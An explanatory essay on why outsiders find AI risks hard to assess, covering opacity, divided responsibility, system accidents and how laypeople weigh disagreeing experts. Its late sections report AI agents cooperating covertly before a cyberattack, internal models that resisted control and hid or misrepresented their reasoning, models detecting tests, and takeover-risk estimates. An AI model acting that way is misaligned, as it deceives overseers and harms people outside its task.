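# Why the Risks of AI Systems Are Hard for Outsiders to Understand

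## Who the outsiders are and what they have to go on

An outsider to an AI system is anyone who has to judge it without having built it. Outsiders include a student asking a chatbot about a rash, a hospital choosing software, a university researcher looking for flaws in a model, an official drafting a rule, and a job applicant who doesn't know that a program is ranking their CV. Most AI engineers are also outsiders to every system except their own, because someone who trains models at one company usually sees little more of a competitor's model than a paying customer does.

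Outsiders want to know what could go wrong with an AI system, how often, and how badly. Most of the people best placed to answer work for the company that built it, and even they cannot answer some of these questions. How well an outsider can answer them depends on what they need to decide and which parts of the system's history they have access to.

### From data to product

A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote, but a modern AI model is built around a huge set of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages, and different developers sometimes handle different stages.

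Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples. A language model, for instance, predicts the next word of a text, and after a poor guess an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve later guesses. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't, alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specification. The result is a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data that can serve as the basis for many products.

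A foundation model has to be built into a system before a person can use it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. At release, a developer can offer the system to the public, sell other companies access so that their software can send requests to the model, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The organisation that uses a model in a product or service is called the deployer, and it may or may not be the company that trained the model. Products keep changing after release, so the version a reviewer examined in March may differ from the one on sale in June.

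No one ever writes down the rules that the finished model follows. An inspector with the complete training code would learn how the company adjusted the weights, but not why the model gives a particular answer.

### What each outsider has to decide

Risk, in its usual technical sense, is the probability of a harmful event combined with the severity of its consequences. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) adapts this definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. A tool that omits one severe allergy in fifty thousand may be much worse than one that misspells one name in fifty.

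Some social scientists prefer to start with what people know and do not know about a system rather than with probabilities. White and Lidskog (2021) take this approach in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, arguing that AI risks often have indeterminate causes. The two approaches overlap, since anyone who puts a number on a risk is also making a claim about how much they know, and for AI systems that claim is often the weakest part of the estimate.

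How much an outsider needs to know depends on the decision in front of them:

- A user decides whether to rely on an answer. The question concerns one case, and the user may have a few seconds for it.
- A buyer decides whether to acquire a tool. Average performance matters here, measured on the buyer's own kind of work and compared with whatever the tool would replace.
- A regulator decides whether to permit a product, and has to think about careless buyers, unusual users and failures too rare for any single customer to notice.
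- Legislators and voters decide whether to support a law, often one about systems that do not exist yet.

Independent researchers mostly supply evidence for other people's decisions. People affected by a system they don't use, such as job applicants, may have to decide whether to object, but first they need to learn that a system was involved.

A fact that is very useful to one of these people can be almost useless to another. If a vendor truthfully reports that its tool is right 98% of the time, that helps a buyer, but a user still can't tell whether the answer on the screen is among the 2% that are wrong. For lawmakers, the difficulty is mostly timing. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published by the United Nations in July 2026, policymakers need scientific evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

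### Where outsiders get their information

Outsiders can start with published documents, such as developers' technical reports, vendors' product pages and regulators' databases, but the company usually chooses what goes in them. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review from November 2025, examined the public claims for 118 AI "scribes", tools sold to British clinicians that turn a consultation into written notes. Vendors explicitly claimed the lowest class of medical-device status for only nine of the products. A clinic reading the other vendors' pages would have had to work out for itself whether medical-device rules applied.

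Outsiders can also run tests. Most have black-box access, which means they can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the system's weights and internal activity. Anyone can have this access to models whose weights are public, but for other models they need the developer's permission.

Everyday use produces far more evidence than formal testing, but that evidence is lopsided because people can report only what they notice. Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans and found that they were widely aware of failures that show up in a system's output, such as invented facts, but much less aware of failures further upstream, such as problematic data collection.

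Incident reports come out after something has gone wrong, and often a piece at a time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. New details were still coming out in mid-August, in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Outsiders also rely on what insiders tell them. These insiders include employees, former employees, contractors, and auditors whom a company has let in. They may be the only people outside management who know a given fact. But shares or grievances may bias their accounts, and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. Outsiders can usually check one insider's account only against another's.

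### What stands in the way

Four features of AI systems make all of this harder. The best known is opacity, which means that a person cannot find out or follow why a system behaves as it does. Its causes range from commercial secrecy to the complexity of trained models. The second is scale. A model has billions or trillions of weights, and a popular system produces so much in a day that no one can read more than a small fraction of it. Third, many parties share the development, so the company answering a customer's questions may not have made the part that failed. Fourth, products can have hidden dependencies, which are components a system relies on without its users or regulators knowing. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. A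 customer who buys a second product as a backup may therefore be unknowingly relying on the same model.

These features produce three obstacles that call for different remedies. The first is that developers and governments sometimes withhold what they know. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, in some cases for defensible reasons such as security or the protection of trade secrets. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI systems but did not release it. Disclosure would remove this obstacle but would have drawbacks.

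In other cases the information is available but hard to interpret, and disclosing more does little to help readers who lack the time or training to use it. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but looking at them teaches hardly anyone much. A published test score is easier to interpret, but a reader still has to know what the test measures and how well it predicts performance outside the laboratory.

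Some facts are unknown even to developers. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and cannot give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. This kind of ignorance is central to White and Lidskog's argument. They say that AI is hard for researchers and developers to comprehend, as well as for citizens and regulators, and that regulation should treat this as a normal condition. Only research can reduce this ignorance, and it may not succeed.

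The three can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A company that declines to say how often its model makes a certain mistake may be hiding the number or may never have measured it.

### An invented example: the hospital's summarising assistant

In this invented example, a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads a patient's past notes and writes a ten-sentence summary for the doctor. The vendor's software sends the notes to a foundation model trained by another company, along with a standing instruction (a prompt) that the vendor wrote, and displays the reply in the hospital's record system. One patient due for surgery has an old note that mentions heavy bleeding after a tooth extraction, but the assistant's summary omits the bleeding.

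Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a real product of this kind, which the records company Epic built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In August and September 2024, ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tried it on recent patient records in a test environment and wrote comments on 147 summaries. Reviewers counted 71 favourable remarks, 46 complaints of missing information and five reports of hallucinations, meaning statements that are wrong or have no basis in the notes. In one of the five, the summary described a narrowed heart valve as moderate, although a cardiology note had recorded it as "severe".

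Suppose the invented hospital produces 500 summaries a day, containing 5,000 sentences in total. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At those rates, the hospital would get roughly 74 hallucinated sentences a day, about 32 of them serious. Asgari and colleagues tested 18 experimental set-ups, so a particular product could do much better or much worse, and it is hard for the hospital to find out which.

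**The patient** has the most to lose of the four people and institutions in the example, and gets the least far in finding the omission. The patient can request and read a copy of the record, but it correctly notes the bleeding episode, so nothing looks wrong. No one at this hospital tells patients about the assistant, and the patient has no reason to ask what a summary left out.

**The doctor** can compare the summary with the notes. This works well for a false statement, because the doctor can check the notes and find no support for it. The only sure way to catch an omission is to read the whole record, which is the work the assistant was meant to save. Kahl and colleagues conclude that missing information is harder to detect than hallucination, and their 46 complaints may be an undercount for the same reason. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions,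 makes the problem worse. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, notes that this bias can lead people to miss things the system did not raise.

**The hospital** can run a trial, as San Diego did, and learn a good deal about common faults but little about rare ones. If its staff check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no dangerous error, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 100 (by a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases). At 500 summaries a day, there could still be as many as five dangerous errors daily. The hospital also needs to compare the AI's summaries with doctors' own, because tired doctors leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, raters gave the AI-written summary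 the higher overall score in 25 of 70 cases, and in one of those the clinician's version had a significant omission.

For anything its own trial doesn't show, the hospital depends on the vendor. It can ask for the prompt, the vendor's test results and the name of the underlying model, but the vendor can refuse or may not have the answers. Even a hospital that knows all this may be unable to change any of it. The San Diego team had to use the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was well over a year old by then. The team also had to work with a limit on text length that sometimes excluded relevant notes, and with one fixed prompt for both emergency and family doctors.

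Federal rules have given American hospitals some help by requiring makers of certified record software to supply "model card" information about AI-based decision support, a category that may or may not include tools that only write summaries. The California Attorney General (2026) compares these cards to a nutrition label. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule from the federal office for health information technology, would remove the requirement.

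**The regulator** may have no file on the product. Under American law, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if, among other conditions, its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. The FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can qualify, although it does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on legal liability for clinical AI, argues that language models cannot meet this condition because the true basis of their output is a calculation over probabilities that no clinician can inspect. A fair reply is that the basis that matters for a summary is the patient's notes, which the doctor can open. But this reply is much less convincing for information the summary omits than for what it includes.

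Britain makes a similar distinction for AI scribes. National Health Executive, a trade publication, reports that tools which only transcribe or summarise clinical conversations for a professional to review are not medical devices under current British rules. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* therefore tells health service organisations to check carefully what their chosen product can do and make sure it has any certification it needs.

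Suppose someone does notice the missing bleeding episode, and the hospital asks why the assistant left it out. The note may have fallen outside the length limit, which the vendor can check. The prompt may have steered the model towards recent events, which the vendor can test by changing the wording. If neither explains it, the vendor has to ask the company that trained the model. Its engineers can inspect every weight but may still be unable to say why the model left the episode out.

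## Theories of why AI systems resist outside understanding

When the invented hospital asks why its assistant left out the bleeding episode, it may find that someone is withholding the facts, that it can't interpret them, or that nobody knows the answer. People tend to call the system "opaque" in all three cases, and much of the theory on the subject is an attempt to distinguish them.

### Opaque to whom, and for what reason

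Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scores. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Other systems are open to inspection, but most people lack the technical skill to read them. The third form comes from machine learning itself and from the scale at which it has to run to be useful.

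One of her examples of the third form is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person asked how they recognise an 8 might mention two loops, one above the other. The network may have no step that corresponds to a loop. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by learned weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, and the weights are whatever numbers gave good scores in training. Each step is simple enough for a schoolchild to check, but there are a great many steps, and they don't form groups that a person would accept as reasons.

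Burrell's three forms of opacity call for different remedies. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and a company with good reasons for confidentiality can disclose to an auditor who agrees not to share the information. Lack of skill calls for education, or for experts who examine the system on other people's behalf. These remedies do little about the third form, the complexity of the models themselves. The options there are to use a simpler model, research ways to explain complex ones, judge the system by its outputs, or not use machine learning for a particular job. If Burrell is right, a law that forces a company to publish its model will help a few specialists but almost no one else. Her distinction also helps expose a common evasion, in which a company says its model is a black box when the customer has asked for something the company does know, such as its test results.

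The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for not defining opacity itself, and treats her third form as a variant of an idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

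On this definition, whether a model is opaque depends on the person and the time. A new mathematical method, for example, may make an obscure calculation easy to follow. Opacity also depends on what counts as relevant. Humphreys points out that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know whether a summary is accurate needs the patient's notes and has no use for the model's weights, though a vendor who wants to stop the same omission from happening again may need them.

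Humphreys thinks most computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. He contrasts this with the ordinary division of labour in research, where no single scientist understands the whole project but the team together does.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) builds on Burrell to distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. In practice, even someone with all the necessary skill may be unable to understand a model because it has too many connections, or because developers may retrain it within months or weeks and replace it before anyone finishes reviewing it. Wood and Rebera also hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle, to developers as well as users. This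 seems too strong, since researchers can already recover some of what goes on inside large models, and nobody knows how far that work will get.

Researchers also dispute whether opacity always comes from the limits of the people trying to understand a system. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado 2021) objects that accounts like those of Burrell and Humphreys trace opacity to shortcomings of the knower, when some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other causes. If this is right, training better experts would not reduce that part of the problem. The dispute makes little difference to a regulator with a decision due this year, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding which research to fund.

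### Seeing inside without understanding

Campaigners and legislators often respond to opacity by demanding that companies let outsiders see inside their systems. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) questions the assumption behind this demand, that someone who can see a system will know how it works and be able to govern it. The paper lists ten limitations of transparency. Some are political, because exposure achieves little against an organisation that can't be shamed, and an organisation ordered to share its records can bury the important page in hundreds of reams of printouts. Others concern knowledge, since even the full code, training data and test data would give only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say precisely where the fault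 was.

The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Humphreys quotes, made a similar point about a glass of water. A powerful enough computer could follow every molecule in the glass, but nobody would know how to find the temperature or the turbulence in the resulting mountain of tape. The tape would contain all the facts, but at the wrong level of description. Someone who downloads an open model's weights has much the same problem.

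Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead of into it, at the people, institutions, data and code that together produce its effects. At the hospital, this would mean watching whether doctors open the notes after reading a summary, and finding out who can change the prompt and what happens to complaints. Ananny and Crawford also draw on research into how children learn about complex systems, which suggests that people learn more by manipulating them than by looking at them. An outsider who can either read a long technical report or run experiments should probably run the experiments. Someone also has to examine the system, and *Transparent to whom*, a paper on algorithmic accountability, concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience.

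Ananny and Crawford accept that access to code may be necessary for accountability and deny only that it is enough, so their argument is not a case for secrecy. It is also much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Weights and code are hard to learn from, but a buyer can make good use of a plain statement that the vendor has never tested its product on surgical patients.

### What developers do not know either

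White and Lidskog divide the characteristics of AI into invisible and visible ones. The invisible ones are its complexity and its inhuman and incomprehensible behaviour. The visible ones are its pervasiveness, its place in the economy and its fragmented regulation, which are open to study but not fully understood. Anyone can see that AI is used in phones, lending, logistics and financial markets, but White and Lidskog think its combined effects are almost impossible to survey.

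The invisible characteristics affect developers as well as outsiders. Engineers assemble software from libraries that other people wrote, run it on hardware and networks they have to trust, and release it into settings they don't control. The trained model can also surprise them. White and Lidskog retell a story from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose student trained a network to detect whether photographs contained animals. The network had instead learned to detect blurry backgrounds, because photographers often blur the background behind an animal. Testing would not have exposed the mistake if the test photographs followed the same pattern.

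They then set out three limits on what anyone can know about AI:

- Nobody can learn everything about how a system will behave before it is in use. Testing takes time and money, and trained networks are incomprehensible.
- New knowledge brings new awareness of what remains unknown.
- Some unknowns are impossible to anticipate, and people discover them, if at all, only afterwards.

The first limit matters most to the argument. The other two apply to every science, including the science behind bridges and vaccines, so they can't explain why AI in particular is hard to judge. Even with these limits, developers know much more than outsiders about almost everything to do with their models, though they don't know enough. A developer can retrain a model with one thing changed and see what happens, or search millions of conversations for a suspected fault, and outsiders usually can do neither.

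White and Lidskog expect research to remove some of this ignorance. In the meantime, they advise people to assume that AI will sometimes fail in ways no one foresaw, and to limit the damage in the places where it is used. The hospital could do this quite simply by having the surgical team ask every patient about past bleeding, whatever the summary says, so that the omission does much less harm.

### Development in many places and by many hands

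The theories so far concern the finished system. The lawyer Matthew Scherer was more worried about how people make it. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, compares AI with the great hazards of the twentieth century, such as nuclear power and industrial pollution. Those needed expensive plants with workers on site, so regulators had little trouble finding out who was creating a risk and where. He describes AI development with four words, two of which sound the same:

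- *Discreet*: people can do the work with little visible infrastructure.
- *Diffuse*: the people working on a single component may be far apart, in different countries and with no contract between them.
- *Discrete*: different people can design the components at different times and places, without any conscious coordination.
- *Opaque*: developers can keep the inner workings secret, and outsiders may be unable to reverse-engineer them.

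He illustrates diffuseness with scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine users, based in at least four countries according to their profiles, made nineteen changes to it. None of them could have known who would later use their work, or for what.

Scherer's description of AI development as "discreet" has aged worst. He wrote that people could contribute to AI from a garage or a dorm room. But he also wrote that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. Pre-training a leading model now takes so many specialised chips that a company can hardly hide the buildings and power supply, so a regulator can work out roughly who is capable of training a frontier model and where. However, the outside of a data centre doesn't reveal what is running inside, and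 its size reveals little about what the resulting model can do. Adapting existing models can still be discreet, since anyone with modest equipment can download a small open model and modify it.

Scherer's other three terms have held up better. Development is less diffuse at the frontier, where a few companies do the main training, but many scattered contributors still produce the libraries, datasets and open models around it. Discreteness has probably grown, since the company that trained the model behind the hospital's assistant may never have heard of the vendor, let alone the hospital. Opacity in Scherer's sense comes mainly from proprietary components, which is close to Burrell's first form of opacity, and large trained models have since added much of her third.

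Scherer noted that although a car has about 30,000 parts, its designers, the makers of the parts and the mechanics who repair it all understand how the parts interact. He doubted that AI systems would be as easy to understand, and thought that both consumers and companies further down the supply chain might miss defects in them.

When development is divided among many people, it is hard to find anyone who can answer for what goes wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) describes organisations in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software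 companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits these barriers for machine learning.

One of Nissenbaum's cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The manufacturer at first could not reproduce the fault. Fritz Hager, a physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, worked out with the machine's operator that the fault appeared when she corrected a setting very quickly. His success is encouraging for outsiders, but it depended on the software being easier to investigate than a trained model. Once Hager had the right sequence of keystrokes, other people could repeat it, and programmers could look for the faulty code. They could not do the same for the hospital's AI assistant, because nobody wrote a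 line of code telling it to skip the bleeding.

When many organisations contribute to a system, each can also plead ignorance more easily. The vendor can truthfully say that it doesn't know how the model was trained, and the developer can truthfully say that it doesn't know how the vendor uses the model. Thompson argues convincingly that ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who didn't foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. Anyone who sells a summarising tool, for example, can foresee that it will leave things out.

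Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how the organisation works and to fix or report structural faults. They should be independent and well informed, but he admits that these requirements conflict, because the best knowledge comes from years inside the organisation and from friends who still work there. The proposal is also harder to apply to AI. Thompson's examples mainly involve organisations that a government or a board can restructure, whereas no one is in charge of the whole chain from data supplier to hospital, so a law or a set of contracts would have to create the overseer's powers.

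### Failures that arise between the parts

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems would have serious accidents even if every company in the chain did its job well. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators had a control-room light that appeared to show the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. They also overestimated how much water the reactor had because of misleading readings from other instruments, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these faults was fairly minor, but together they damaged the reactor core.

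Perrow blamed accidents on two properties of a system. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event quickly follows another, leaving little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its many problems rarely turn into disasters. Perrow called accidents "normal" in systems with both properties because he expected them to happen occasionally whatever the operators did. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

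If this applies to AI, an outsider who examines each component separately will miss some of the most serious risks. Scherer cites a real case of automated systems behaving this way, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and had a huge effect on markets in a very short time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) extends the idea to AI agents, programs that act with some independence. In one scenario, agents that trade electricity on a smart grid start to follow one another and make prices volatile, which no one could have deduced from the behaviour of a single agent. The paper's scenarios are constructed, so they don't show how often such things will happen.

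Perrow's second property may be more useful to outsiders, because they can often judge it without knowing anything about the model. Wood and Rebera imagine a system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human guard checks the video before anyone acts, the guard can catch the mistake. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon that is out of radio range, there may be no one who can stop it. The model and its error are the same in both cases, but an outsider can tell the cases apart by asking what happens after the error and how fast.

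The theory has weaknesses. Perrow had no measure of complexity or coupling and placed industries on his chart by judgement, so it is easy to decide after an accident that the system was the dangerous kind. He also classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but airline travel became much safer in the decades after he wrote.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

The best objection to everything above is that outsiders may not need to understand AI, just as they don't need to understand aircraft or drugs. Very few passengers could explain how a jet engine works, and hardly any patients know what a tablet does in the body. Sometimes the experts don't know either. Aspirin had been on sale for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics work. Yet governments regulate aircraft and drugs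 fairly well, and it is reasonable for people to rely on both.

Some of the theorists would partly agree. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long debated whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to trust its readings. A post on Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, argues that people recognised opaque processes in nature and society long before computers, and that much of what goes on in our brains is hidden from us too. People can still reasonably trust a doctor, so opacity alone does not make good judgement impossible.

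One reply is that the makers of an aircraft understand it between them, even though no one person knows the whole machine. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing, for example. Humphreys contrasts this ordinary division of labour with computational opacity. The point about aircraft is fair, but aspirin shows that regulators can manage without this kind of shared understanding.

A clinical trial is informative because the tablet stays the same and the regulator approves it for a stated condition and dose. A trial can still miss rare harms, just as the hospital's check of 300 summaries could, so regulators also rely on reports and further studies after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its American approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Researchers could at least combine five years of evidence about the same molecule. An AI company,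 by contrast, may replace its model several times in that period, and its customers may use each version for thousands of purposes that nobody tested. Some models can also tell when they are being tested.

This reply is strong for general-purpose systems but rather weak for narrow ones. A regulator could approve one fixed version of a medical tool for one stated use and ask for new evidence when the vendor changes it. But this would slow down repairs, including those that make the tool safer.

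Defenders of the theories can also say that drugs and aircraft are safe because of institutions that AI mostly lacks. Drug makers have to run trials before they sell a drug, and crash investigators can recover the flight recorder and demand documents. This is true, but it concedes a lot to the objection, because governments can build institutions. Scherer, despite his worries about AI development, also thought effective regulation was possible. He proposed limited liability for makers of certified systems and strict liability for makers of uncertified ones, who would have to pay for harm even if they had not been negligent.

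Withheld information and divided responsibility can also cause oversight to fail in industries where the engineering is well understood. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down, and left it out of the pilots' manual. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff and did not fully understand the system. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. But investigators had flight data, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days of the second crash. After a failure in an AI product, an outside investigator may have only the logs that the companies choose to hand over.

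The objection therefore refutes the claim that outsiders must understand how a system works before they can judge its risks. They need instead a stable product, a stated use, a sensible comparison and the power to collect evidence before and after release. The hospital's assistant could meet most of these conditions if the vendor agreed to keep the version fixed, because it has one job and doctors' own summaries provide the comparison. A general chatbot is much harder to assess this way. The same model may explain a rash to one person and write trading software for another, and no regulator has a list of everything else people will ask it to do.

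## Judging experts whose claims one cannot check

Few outsiders will collect their own evidence about a general chatbot, let alone about a model that its developer hasn't released. Most of what they believe about AI risk comes from researchers, company employees and journalists who know more than they do. In late 2026 some of these people were giving alarming accounts, while other well-qualified people thought the alarm was mistaken. Philosophers had spent decades studying how a layperson should respond when experts disagree.

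### Why relying on an expert can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by observing that people have little evidence for most of their beliefs. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, and he accepted relativity although he couldn't follow the mathematics. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has done the necessary research. If those reasons were not enough, people would become less rational as knowledge grew, because each person would hold a smaller share of the evidence behind their beliefs.

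Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics experiment with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. He thinks someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

The argument has limits. A chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A layperson can also reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Hardwig notes that motives matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments directly. But most AI experts are themselves outsiders to a company's unreleased models, so they can't test claims about those models this way.

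Hardwig offers little guidance for cases where experts disagree. He says that if even the best experts are divided, a layperson must either suspend judgement or choose on some basis that isn't rational.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is somewhat more hopeful. He asks how a novice who hears two experts contradict each other could have good reason to trust one of them more, and considers five kinds of evidence:

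- **Arguments.** Novices usually can't judge technical premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns against relying on fluency, because a skilled debater can sound better informed than they are.
- **Agreement.** Other experts may side with one of the two.
- **Appraisals by third parties.** Other experts may rate the two people's competence, directly or by awarding degrees and jobs.
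- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of those that nonprofit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. (Companies may also have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap.)
- **Track record.** Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right.

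Agreement among experts is easy to misuse as evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Goldman uses probabilities to show that once one expert has made a claim, a second expert's agreement is further evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a novice thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and consults an expert who raises the alarm about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If the expert raises the alarm about this model, the odds that it is dangerous become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second, equally good expert tests the model separately and agrees, the odds multiply by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. But the probability stays at 80% if the second expert just repeats the first, since he would have agreed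 whether or not the model was dangerous. Many real cases are in between. If a colleague who would endorse 90% of correct warnings and 60% of false ones reviews the first expert's report and endorses it, the probability rises to about 86%.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle has at least one plausible exception. When a novice doesn't know how good an expert is, it is informative that careful people have chosen to follow her.

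### The dispute of late 2026

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series organised by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military.

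News reports then published several of Christiano's estimates. In an interview published on 16 November, he saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of an actual takeover in that time at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), and the chance within three years at around 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). These estimates are compatible, because a system could have the ability to overthrow a government without doing so. But someone who read only one of the headlines could easily misunderstand his view.

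*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. They also said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

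The best-known sceptics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were nothing like a separate species. When Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work it was automating, some readers took it as a sign of an approaching "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Narayanan replied in September 2026 that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of that. He pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify, and this to limit the pace.

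Other sceptics go further. Newport states in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) says in *Hyster-AI* that the fears about AI have no basis in reality.

### Arguments, agreement and credentials

A layperson can partly assess the arguments. The Knight essay set out a worldview and did not try to answer every objection. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, disputes six of the essay's theses and points to public debates between the two sides. Anyone can watch these and note which objections go unanswered. Some of Narayanan's premises are also easy to check, such as whether software companies still employ engineers. But outsiders, including Narayanan, can't check the employees'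 most important claims, because these concern tests inside the AI companies.

Part of the Axios report has public support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. This is good evidence that the internal models are extremely capable, but little evidence about whether anyone can control them. It makes Newport's flat denial harder to defend. It weakens Narayanan's argument less, because the bottlenecks he has in mind are mostly outside the model.

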